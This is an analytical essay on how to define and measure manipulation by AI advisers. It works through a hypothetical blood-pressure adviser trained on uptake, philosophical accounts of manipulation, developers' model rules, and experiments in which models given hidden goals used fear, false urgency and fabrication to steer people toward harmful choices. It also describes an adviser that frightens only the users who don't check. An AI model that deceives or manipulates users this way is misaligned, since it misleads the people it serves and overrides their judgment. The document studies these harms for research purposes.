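On Michael Klenk's account, even a plain explanation can be manipulative, depending on why the adviser gave it. Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. The manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons.

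A manipulator in this sense may care a great deal about whether the person *has* good reasons. A school cafeteria manager may want children to eat vegetables because vegetables are good for them. If he puts the vegetables first in the line simply because children take what comes first, he is not trying to show them why they should eat them. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but he treats whether it is wrong as a separate question and suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly.

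Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that, to reveal reasons, a method of influence must make a person more likely to act on her reasons because she recognises them. The method can be an emotional message rather than an argument, such as a picture of a diseased lung that makes a smoker take seriously what he already knows. Klenk counts influence as manipulative if the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed reasons.

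Klenk first called such influence careless, which was misleading because many manipulators plan with great care. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls it indifferent and restates the view so that a manipulator doesn't need a mind. On this view, whether a system manipulates depends on why it uses one method and not another. For example, a video site's recommender may offer someone an extremist video because such videos keep people watching. Whether the video gives the viewer any reason to watch it doesn't help explain the choice.

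The same argument applies to a blood-pressure adviser trained only on results. It chooses between messages solely by how many recipients reach the target, so helping patients see their reasons earns reward only when it brings more of them to the target. If a plain explanation brings 420 people to the target and a photograph of a smiling doctor with the words "Take it today" brings 421, the adviser will send the photograph. It therefore fails Klenk's test, because it would send whatever worked best, even if that revealed no reasons.

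This argument doesn't require the adviser to say anything false. If its designers remove the warning and the photograph, the adviser sends patients the plain explanation, which is true, but only because it is the most effective message left. Gorin describes a similar case of a politician who cares only about global warming but, to win office, adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues well for them. Gorin thinks the politician manipulates voters even if those policies are right and her arguments are good.

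The argument is weaker when results have only partly shaped an adviser. In the trial of medication reminders, for example, the researchers had written every text. If developers also reward an adviser for accurate and complete explanations, that reward is part of why it gives them.

### Tested leaflets and readers who check

Many respectable organisations also choose their messages by how well they work. A health agency might write several accurate leaflets about a drug, test each on a sample of patients, and print the one that leads the most patients to take it. If choosing messages by their results makes the adviser manipulative, it seems to make the agency manipulative too, which is hard to believe.

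The agency differs from the adviser if it would refuse to print the exaggerated warning. Its concern for accuracy then partly explains why patients receive the leaflet they do. Klenk makes a similar allowance for a marketer whose poster lists the actual benefits of a new medicine. On Klenk's view, the marketer has to care whether the poster shows people the reasons they have, even if he doesn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past.

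This defence doesn't entirely clear the agency, because it still uses uptake to choose among its accurate leaflets. One leaflet might get the highest uptake because of its colour, because it says "one fifth" or, as the Norwegian experiment on blood-pressure drugs suggests, because it gives people less information. The agency could instead choose leaflets by testing whether readers understand the benefits and side effects, so selection by effect is not always manipulative. Klenk himself acknowledges a risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

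Another reply is that careful users can keep the adviser honest. If patients act only on reasons that they have checked, good reasons are the most effective method, and training for results will favour them. We can work out how many patients would have to check. Suppose that a share *c* of patients check what they read and ignore the warning, while the plain explanation works equally well on everyone. The warning's gain over silence then falls from 200 people to

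200 × (1 − *c*)

people, which is less than the plain explanation's gain of 120 when *c* is greater than 0.4. If more than 40% of patients check, the plain explanation earns more.

This protection disappears if the adviser can send different messages to different people. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients check. Sending everyone the plain explanation adds 120 people, and sending everyone the warning adds 100. But an adviser that has learned who checks can send the explanation to the 500 who do, which adds 60, and the warning to the 500 who don't, which adds 100, for a total of 160. The adviser therefore does best by frightening only the people who don't check. Checking is also a poor defence against selective framing, because a patient who checks the "one fifth" figure will find that it is accurate.

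Even if every patient checked, Klenk would probably still call the adviser manipulative. He imagines a trickster politician who discovers that voters are rational and switches to sound arguments because they now win votes. The charge is more convincing about the adviser, whose messages would change if patients stopped checking, than about the messages themselves. It is hard to object to the messages when patients would hear just what a good doctor would have told them.

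Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulative acts from manipulated behaviour. He thinks someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, whether or not the cause of the injustice has intentions. This can happen even when the belief behind the behaviour is true. If Othello's wife really had been unfaithful, he could still complain about how Iago had brought him to believe it. A patient whom an adviser tricks into a correct decision could make the same complaint. It is much harder to see how an indifferent adviser does a patient an injustice by giving him a full and accurate explanation.

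### What an AI system intends

Most of these accounts concern someone who intends to influence another person. Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of this. It is still unclear whether a trained algorithm can meet even this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one could drop the requirement of intent or speak only of "manipulation-like" influence. One could also hold the designers responsible for taking too little care.

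AI researchers have tried to define manipulation more precisely. Carroll and colleagues compare definitions along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a single definition, because each has problems. For example, a system with random settings has a remote chance of behaving manipulatively without any incentive to do so.

On one account, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes an adviser that regularly frightens patients from one that happens to try a frightening message once during training. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

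Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Nagging is hard to place in this division, because a patient who gives in to hourly texts never agreed to them but could have gone on refusing.

Defining manipulation by harm is difficult because people disagree about which changes are harmful. Some researchers avoid that dispute by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would then count as manipulative. Such a system is meant to change what the student believes, and it is useful only if it does.

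In 2021, Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition of manipulation for language models that does not require intent. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the person's response must benefit the AI system in some way, and the system must have bypassed her rational deliberation, given her a faulty mental state or confronted her with repercussions. The last three conditions closely resemble the accounts based on bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

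The blood-pressure adviser's benefit is its reward. The exaggerated warning counts as manipulation because it also produces a faulty belief. The plain explanation earns reward too, but it meets none of the other conditions, so it doesn't count, whatever the adviser would have sent instead. Klenk's account could classify an adviser as manipulative when Kenton and colleagues' definition would not. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too broad, because it might include a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions.

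Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define intent in terms of why a system chose its policy, or rule for acting. An agent that chose one action over another intended an outcome if the rejected action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting and excludes outcomes that made no difference to the choice.

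The adviser chose the warning, which brings 500 people to the target, over the plain explanation, which brings 420. Now imagine that the plain explanation somehow left patients with the same exaggerated fear. It would then bring 500 people to the target as well. Writing *U* for the reward, the condition is

E[*U* after the warning] ≤ E[*U* after the explanation, with the warning's effect on fear].

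The adviser intended the fear as a means to its reward, because 500 ≤ 500. The warning might also spoil some patients' holidays. If the explanation spoiled them too, it would still bring only 420 people to the target. Since 500 ≤ 420 is false, the adviser did not intend to spoil the holidays.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward, the same kind of path that Everitt and colleagues' control incentives require. Ward and colleagues also argue that their definition improves on an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which a video app could intend something it has no power to cause, such as a user falling asleep with the app still running.

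Intent in this sense doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice. Suppose the adviser can send only the plain explanation or nothing. If silence gave patients the same understanding of the drug, it would bring the same 420 people to the target. So the adviser intends patients to understand the drug. Klenk could answer that the adviser intends this understanding only as a means, and would abandon it for anything more effective. Developers could test this by putting the warning back on the adviser's list of options.

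Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test for systems whose goals nobody can inspect. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. For example, a developer could tell the adviser that a patient already expects a stroke within the year. If the adviser then stops warning the patient, this suggests that the warning was meant to create that expectation.

The test is reliable only for a system that always finds the best policy and changes its behaviour only to gain reward. Ward and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the extra remark made the danger more obvious.

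### When the person benefits

The easiest defence of the exaggerated warning is that it makes some people healthier. Philosophers have debated this kind of defence for nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better. Putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge. So is telling a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, if the surgeon chooses those words to encourage her to have it.

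The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. That view implies that a nudge that helps someone cannot be even slightly wrong, but people still argue about whether a nudge is manipulative after agreeing that it helps.

Some defenders of nudges say that framing is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention either survival or death first. The standard reply compares this to a crowded train on which passengers can't help bumping into each other. If one of them deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview, he isn't excused because accidental bumps were inevitable. The example shows that an unavoidable influence can be wrong when someone uses it on purpose. But it is persuasive partly because the bump harms the rival, and a helpful nudge does no such harm.

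Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong: it fails to respect people's dignity and autonomy, and it takes choices away from the people whose lives they affect. The second reason should matter even to someone who cares only about welfare. For example, an adviser that measures a patient's blood pressure doesn't know how much she minds a drug making her drowsy at work. If it frightens her into taking the drug, it overrides her judgment about whether the benefit is worth the drowsiness.

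Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend is probably justified, but helping her honestly would have been better, if possible. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it that other considerations may outweigh.

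On this view, the exaggerated warning needs a justification that the plain explanation does not. Saving someone from an imminent stroke might justify it. The benefit is much smaller if the patients are like the low-risk man in the Norwegian experiment. If 14 in 1,000 benefit, about one of the 80 extra people who take the drug because of the warning would avoid cardiovascular disease within ten years. The other 79 would take pills for ten years without that benefit, and the adviser could have sent all of them an honest message instead.

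Some philosophers deny that there is always a reason against manipulating someone. Cohen uses the word so broadly that it covers calming a nervous guest to make conversation easier, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient whose illness makes it hard for her to choose what she judges best, so her doctor frames the options to get her to choose it. Gorin calls this manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because the patient can't respond properly to reasons then and her own reasons support the choice. Blood-pressure readings don't show whether either of these things is true of a patient, so an adviser trained on them can't tell this patient from one who fully understood the drug and didn't want it.

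## Tests based on what the user would endorse or the adviser could disclose

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines a statement as manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further away from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. This definition depends on the statement's effect on people's choices, whereas most philosophical accounts judge a message by how it works or why someone sent it. The exaggerated warning about blood pressure would be manipulative if the patients who took the drug because of it would tend to think, after learning and considering the facts, that refusing was better.

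A person is in semi-ideal conditions when someone has shown her all the public information relevant to the choice and she has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. She doesn't have to reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney sets the standard this low so that researchers can put real people in roughly these conditions and ask them. If the standard were perfect rationality, someone else would have to decide what a perfectly rational patient would want.

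To endorse a choice is to judge it appropriate for the situation the person was actually in. Suppose a patient has heard that the drug reacts badly with her hay fever tablets, and she calls a pharmacist before starting it. If she had read everything, she would know the rumour was false and start at once. Even then, she would approve of having called, because she didn't know the rumour was false at the time.

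Tarsney defines deception in the same way, as moving a person's beliefs further from what they would be under semi-ideal conditions. A man puts his chance of cardiovascular disease in the next ten years at 4%, but under semi-ideal conditions he would put it at 7%. A plain explanation that raises his estimate to 6% brings him closer. A warning that raises it to 60% leaves him 53 points off instead of 3, so it is deceptive, even though he had underestimated the risk. Tarsney considers a message manipulative if it tends to make a person choose something that she would, on reflection, consider worse than what she would have chosen without it.

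### Why intent, secrecy and welfare are missing

Tarsney leaves out intent to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have intentions and how anyone could tell. The intentions of the people behind a system cannot always be used instead. A political campaign might have a language model write thousands of individual texts without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds a similar weakness in definitions based on trickery, which fit people who use AI to deceive better than they fit a system that misleads by itself.

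He does not require manipulation to be covert, because an advertisement can manipulate people who recognise it as an advertisement. Hourly nagging therefore counts as manipulation if it gets a patient to take a pill they would refuse on reflection.

The definition also avoids any outside judgment of what is good for people. An adviser that aimed at their objective welfare might hide a vaccine's side effects from those who would overreact to them, or exaggerate how quickly exercise makes people feel better. Tarsney thinks that permitting this would in effect train AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. Under his definition, if a man who hates taking pills would still refuse the blood-pressure drug after reading everything, refusing is the choice that counts, even if a health official considers every refusal a mistake.

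### Counting the people who would not agree

Tarsney would measure manipulation directly by comparing people's baseline choices, their choices after seeing the AI's messages, and the choices they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. The table applies this to the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, 300 of whom would take the drug without any message. The endorsement figures are invented, and neither message changes anyone else's choice.

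| | Plain explanation | Exaggerated warning |
|---|---|---|
| People the message adds | 120 | 200 |
| Of these, would endorse taking the drug | 115 | 110 |
| Would not endorse it | 5 | 90 |

The warning beats the plain explanation by 200 to 120 on an outcome reward, but the plain explanation leads slightly on the number of endorsed choices, by 115 to 110. Tarsney's definition instead applies to each message separately, and depends on whether the message tends to move people away from what they would endorse. The warning moved 110 people towards what they would endorse and misled 90 into a choice they would reject, so it passes if we simply count people.

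We could apply the test to each person instead. The warning then manipulated the 90 but not the 110, and the 90 would surely want that verdict. But the plain explanation also manipulated 5 people, who may have misread a sentence or given it too much weight. Almost any useful leaflet will mislead somebody in this way, so this test needs a tolerable failure rate. The plain explanation fails for about 4% of the people it adds, and the warning for 45%. Tarsney's wording, which concerns what a statement "tends" to do to "its addressee", doesn't settle where between these the limit should lie, or whether to use an average at all.

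Averages also depend on whom we include. Suppose 100 of the 200 people added by the warning are at high risk, and 90 of them would endorse taking the drug, while the other 100 are at low risk, and only 20 of them would. The warning passes for all 200 and for the high-risk group, but it clearly fails for the low-risk group. If its other messages were good, an adviser that writes to each patient separately could frighten mainly low-risk patients and still look acceptable on average. Tarsney suggests testing a system on many people and a wide range of choices, which is sensible for an overall score but could hide this pattern.

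Comparing the warning with the plain explanation instead of silence gives a clearer result. Sending the warning rather than the explanation puts 80 more people on the drug, but 5 fewer people make a choice they would endorse and 85 more make one they would not. The warning looks bad even without a failure rate. Using this comparison would change Tarsney's definition, though, and someone would have to decide which alternative messages the adviser should have considered.

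Using silence as the baseline also misses manipulative messages that keep people from changing their minds. Volunteers in the Norwegian experiment were less willing to take the drug after reading about its effects. An adviser rewarded for uptake could send such people a cheerful message that discourages them from looking anything up. They would have taken the drug if the adviser had said nothing, so by this baseline the message hasn't changed that choice and doesn't count as manipulating it, however much it helps the adviser.

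### Bad methods that lead to endorsed choices

The 110 people who would endorse taking the drug have a complaint too, because the adviser frightened them with an exaggeration. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception as a "process harm" because it always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. That harm remains even though the decision was good.

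Tarsney replies that bypassing someone's deliberation can be harmless. A patient may take the word of a trustworthy adviser, or respond by intuition to a message that leads her to a wise choice. He thinks we should ask whether people reach beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. His definition of deception also covers part of the complaint. The 110 would endorse taking the drug, but not the belief that they will probably have a stroke within the year, so the warning deceived them even if it didn't manipulate them.

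This answer is much weaker when the influence is pressure. A patient who gives in to hourly texts and later agrees that taking the pill was sensible has formed no false belief and made no choice she rejects, but she can still object to the texts. Process-based accounts of manipulation explain her objection better than Tarsney's does.

The adviser may also influence the reflection. If a patient spends her day of reading asking the same adviser questions, the adviser helps set the standard by which researchers will judge it. Months of friendly messages about her readings could do the same. The problem gets worse if developers use endorsement as a reward, because the adviser then has an incentive to control what the patient later approves of. Tarsney doesn't address this. Researchers could detect some of the adviser's influence by having a random half of the patients reflect before they meet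 it. If 40% of this group endorse taking the drug, compared with 60% of those who reflect afterwards with the same information and time, the adviser has probably shifted the standard, though the comparison wouldn't show which group was right.

The restriction to public information is a particular problem for personal advice. An adviser may hold a patient's home readings, which show that her blood pressure is high only when she visits a clinic. Taken literally, semi-ideal conditions exclude these readings because they aren't public. An adviser could therefore withhold them and still steer her towards the choice she would endorse without them. The obvious fix is to include whatever the adviser knows about the user, though this would somewhat reduce her privacy during testing.

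### Defensive systems and labels

Direct measurement takes a lot of human work. If each of the 1,000 patients spent one eight-hour day reading about the drug, evaluating a single decision would take 8,000 hours. Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and calls this "not remotely realistic" at scale. Developers can also easily make new variants of a model, each of which might mislead people in its own way.

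He would therefore assign most of the work to "defensive systems", AI systems trained to spot misleading statements by other AI systems and attach useful context. Developers could train one by rewarding notes that move people's beliefs and choices towards those that sustained inquiry would produce. This would still require careful human reflection, but perhaps only once for each generation of AI. A note on the exaggerated warning might give the actual risk with and without the drug. Governments could require such notes, companies could agree to attach them, or charities could offer them through a browser extension.

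Tarsney combines this with "extreme transparency", under which AI-generated content would carry a record of which model variant wrote it, the prompt and the full unedited output. These records would expose a campaign that asked a model to mislead voters or quoted it selectively. They would reveal less about the blood-pressure adviser, whose prompt might only ask it to help patients decide. It exaggerates because of the reward it received in training, which none of the records would show. Knowing the model variant would still help a defensive system notice that this adviser exaggerates regularly.

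A defensive system can also be wrong or biased. Tarsney would make such notes compulsory only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for example by collecting feedback from a random sample of the population. He expects honest systems to have an advantage even over more capable misleading ones, because it is usually easier to lead someone towards what she would believe on reflection than away from it, and because liars have to keep their stories consistent. The need for consistency doesn't help against "one fifth", which is true and fits with everything else the adviser might write.

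Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, criticises Tarsney's definition of deception for looking only at effects. Berger thinks the definition is too broad for identifying large-scale risks because it includes fairly simple, less dangerous forms of deception as well as strategic ones. On Berger's definition, a system strategically deceives someone when it holds that a claim is false, wants the person to believe it, expects its behaviour to produce that belief, and acts for this reason. "Holding" and "wanting" here require only internal states that guide behaviour in the right way, and even a thermostat has very simple states of this kind.

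A similar objection applies to Tarsney's definition of manipulation. One adviser might exaggerate a risk because it has confused two drugs, and another because frightened patients take more pills. If both mislead 90 people, they do the same damage, and Tarsney's definition rightly treats them alike. But a developer who wants to predict what each will do next has to distinguish them, since only the second is likely to try another tactic when the exaggeration stops working. Tarsney accepts that a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances. His definition is more useful for deciding whether patients need protection, and Berger's is more useful for investigating the system.

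### If the user knew how it worked

A disclosure test is much quicker, because nobody has to spend a day reading. A message passes if it would still have its effect if the user knew how it worked. If the exaggerated warning included the sentence "We have overstated your risk, because frightened people are more likely to take the drug," most of the fear would disappear, and the uptake with it. For "one fifth", the adviser would disclose that it chose this figure because it sounds bigger than 1.4 percentage points, and the figure would lose some of its appeal.

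The plain explanation should pass the disclosure test. The adviser might be a little embarrassed to tell patients, "We chose this text because it persuades more people than saying nothing does," but the benefits and side effects would be just as real after patients had read that. The explanation can therefore pass even when the adviser is indifferent to people's reasons, though it would then fail under Klenk's account.

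The disclosure test classifies the exaggerated warning as manipulative even for the 110 people who would endorse their choice, whom Tarsney's definition of manipulation excludes. The test performs badly on nagging, because a patient who knows that the adviser will text him every hour until he gives in may still give in. It also classifies some harmless influences as manipulative, such as a joke that calms a nervous patient but may not work if someone explains its purpose first.

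We can also ask whether the adviser would accept the user knowing why the advice was framed as it was. This is a useful question for people. A doctor who mentions only the deaths from a treatment, and would hate his patient to find out why, has good reason to suspect himself of manipulation. But an AI trained only to get its advice followed would have a reason to avoid disclosure only if disclosure made people less likely to follow the advice, so asking what it would accept adds nothing to asking what would still work. It may also have learned that "one fifth" works without representing why, in which case it can't explain its choice. Its developers could more usefully ask whether they would print their rule for selecting messages beside every message.

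Both versions of the test are hypothetical, so an influence can pass even if no one told the user anything. Measuring how far real disclosures protect people requires experiments.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) suggests a test that users can apply themselves. As Tarsney describes it, AI systems would first have to meet a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Users could then ask an adviser whether they would significantly change their minds after a day of independent research, or whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. A patient who had read only "one fifth" could learn in seconds that a day's reading might well change his decision.

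Tarsney considers this useful but insufficient. People can't ask an advertisement questions, and an unwary user won't think to ask. A very capable adviser might also gain so much trust that asking seems unnecessary, or find an answer that misleads without being clearly false. Wrong answers are also hard to detect, because a patient who is told that research wouldn't change his mind has little reason to do any. Developers could check these answers by paying a random sample of such patients to do the day's research and counting how many change their minds.

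### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current edition on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values, including supporting human agency. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports a new principle of helping users to understand and decide for themselves.

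The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec uses an idea close to Tarsney's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model may say so and help the user reflect, but it must not treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made. Under this rule, an adviser could not justify frightening the 110 people on the grounds that they would have agreed in the end, a defence that Tarsney's definition permits.

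In an earlier edition, published in October, OpenAI (2025) told the model never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering included psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selective emphasis. It also counted deliberately withholding information as lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. That definition would cover an adviser that deliberately left out "1.4 percentage points", although users and developers could override the rule on lying.

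Both rules are difficult to apply to an adviser trained on outcomes. Higher uptake could be considered either the adviser's own agenda or that of the clinic that pays for it. The October 2025 edition also told models not to try to influence users' conclusions, which, read strictly, would forbid the plain explanation. OpenAI evidently did not intend to ban all persuasion, since the model was supposed to argue for taxes when a user asked it to change his mind about them.

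The October 2025 edition did not require models to pass a disclosure test. A developer could instruct a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know. Tarsney's requirement to publish prompts would reveal the instruction. OpenAI was stricter about ChatGPT, where it barred outside customisation from introducing biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

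That edition also listed "red lines", including not letting anyone use the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Mowshowitz found that the 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases. One such case is choosing between "one fifth" and "1.4 percentage points" for a patient who would benefit from the drug.

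Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally favors cultivating good values and judgment over imposing strict rules. Anthropic accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and thinks clear rules make most sense when, for instance, errors would be very serious. Judgment could help an adviser see that a true figure will mislead a particular patient, a problem that a short list of forbidden techniques might miss. But an outsider can check whether the adviser followed a rule such as "always give the absolute risk" far more easily than whether it used good judgment.

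Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, now old, for adherence to such documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. For these scores, each company's model judged its own answers. A model that fails to flag "one fifth" as misleading when writing to a patient may also fail to flag it when grading the message.

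## Measuring manipulation in AI advice

A clinic that wants to know whether its blood-pressure adviser manipulates patients could measure how often the adviser uses manipulative tactics (frequency), how far it changes what patients believe or do (effect), or whether patients end up worse off (harm). An adviser can score high on one of these and low on another. In the table, three invented advisers each write to 1,000 patients. A patient counts as worse off if she starts the drug but would have refused it on reflection.

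| What the adviser sends | Messages with a manipulative tactic | Extra people on the drug | Of these, worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain explanation | 0 | 120 | 5 |
| A clumsy appeal to guilt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| An exaggerated warning | 1,000 | 200 | 90 |

Counting tactics scores the appeal to guilt the same as the exaggerated warning, even though the appeal changes nobody's mind. Counting extra people on the drug makes the plain explanation look more than half as bad as the warning. Harm is closest to what the clinic cares about, but the adviser that appeals to guilt would pass if the clinic counted only harm. Patients can reasonably resent such appeals even when they don't work, and the clinic would want to know about them before the adviser got better at making them.

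### Eight tactics and ten thousand people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind researchers with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured separately how often manipulation occurred and what effect it had. Each participant rated their opinion of a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 Google model, for at least five exchanges, while others turned over cards with written arguments.

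In both versions, the model had a hidden goal of moving people to one side. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and the other was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information. The cards were one-sided too. The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and ended on the side that the model or the cards favoured, calculated from the published results.

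| Topic | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

A second language model checked the AI's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the AI told not to deceive. Replies with these tactics were more than three times as common from the AI told to manipulate, but 49% of people changed sides after talking to it, compared with 46% for the other AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

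Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on institutions and the media. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. *CogManip* (2026) reports that some fairly rare tactics, such as fabricating information and faking authority, had large effects, but on simulated users. Simulating users can also change how often an AI manipulates. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of manipulative replies from the AI told to manipulate rose from 30.3% to 64.5%.

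The counts of tactics are uncertain. The model that counted them was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who looked at a small sample agreed slightly more with the model than with those raters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and about −0.05 with the raters.

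Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour, by offering participants a chance to spend part of their bonus. In the finance task, 62% of participants who talked to the AI told to manipulate them staked extra money on their chosen portfolio, compared with 60% of those who talked to the AI told not to deceive them and 52% of those given the cards. Participants backed whichever portfolio they had chosen, so the result may reflect greater confidence as much as obedience to the AI. In the policy and health tasks, the AI did not reliably change whether people gave up money.

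The AI seems to have had the most influence in finance and the least in health, but the comparison group affects this ranking. The comparison group's health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made the AI's advantage smaller. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, they were more likely to commit themselves to an action, although fewer of them became more convinced of their original view. This shows that a change of belief can be a poor predictor of behaviour. But the comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so they don't show that the AI had more influence in one country than in another.

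None of these figures measures harm directly. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and each pair offered a reasonable trade-off, such as between a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't. Akbulut and colleagues treat changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm, but acknowledge that honest persuasion could also have caused them.

### A neutral adviser for comparison

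In a smaller experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary problems each, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three designed to be harmful. A harmful purchase could be over budget, carry hidden subscription costs or not exist at all.

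Participants rated the options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The AI was one of three agents, all versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and all had information about the participant's personality. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

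| Agent | Moved to a harmful option: purchases | Moved to a harmful option: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Strategy-equipped | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of techniques added nothing measurable to these shifts, so the hidden goal was enough. The neutral agent's results matter just as much. Without them, it would be tempting to blame manipulation for all of the 61.4%, but many people moved to a harmful option after talking to an agent that was trying to help. The difference, about 33 percentage points, is a better estimate of what the hidden goal added. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for purchases, which would make the difference about 26 points.)

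Participants' opinions of the agents did little to reveal the manipulation. In the purchasing task, 86.8% found the manipulative agent helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. More participants, 28.9%, were suspicious of the strategy-equipped agent, so its techniques seem to have made its manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

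This comes closer to measuring harm, but Sabour and colleagues decided in advance which option was best. That is easy to defend when the alternative is a product that doesn't exist, but harder when someone would rather avoid a friend for a while than talk things through. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody asked participants weeks later whether they still preferred the option they had moved to.

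### Detecting tactics and predicting belief

People usually ask an AI for advice about their own problems, which may involve beliefs that are harder to call right or wrong. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) let 1,035 people in the US and the UK choose a question they might really ask, such as whether to start investing. Their dataset, PUPPET, has six groups of participants. In four groups, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive and could use manipulative tactics. It had a harmful incentive, such as selling something, in two of these groups and a prosocial one in the other two. The remaining two groups talked to a neutral assistant. The AI used a profile of the participant in only one group of each pair.

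Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, and a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. A repeat with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced almost the same average change.

Shen and colleagues then tried automated methods from earlier research on all 1,035 conversations, to see whether detecting manipulative language would show how far a person's belief had moved. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the AI had been overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

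A weak correlation isn't surprising, because a tactic that put someone off counted the same as one that won them over, and honest advice can also change people's minds. The detectors may still be good at finding tactics, but a developer can't use them to estimate an adviser's influence, and a low score doesn't show that the influence is small.

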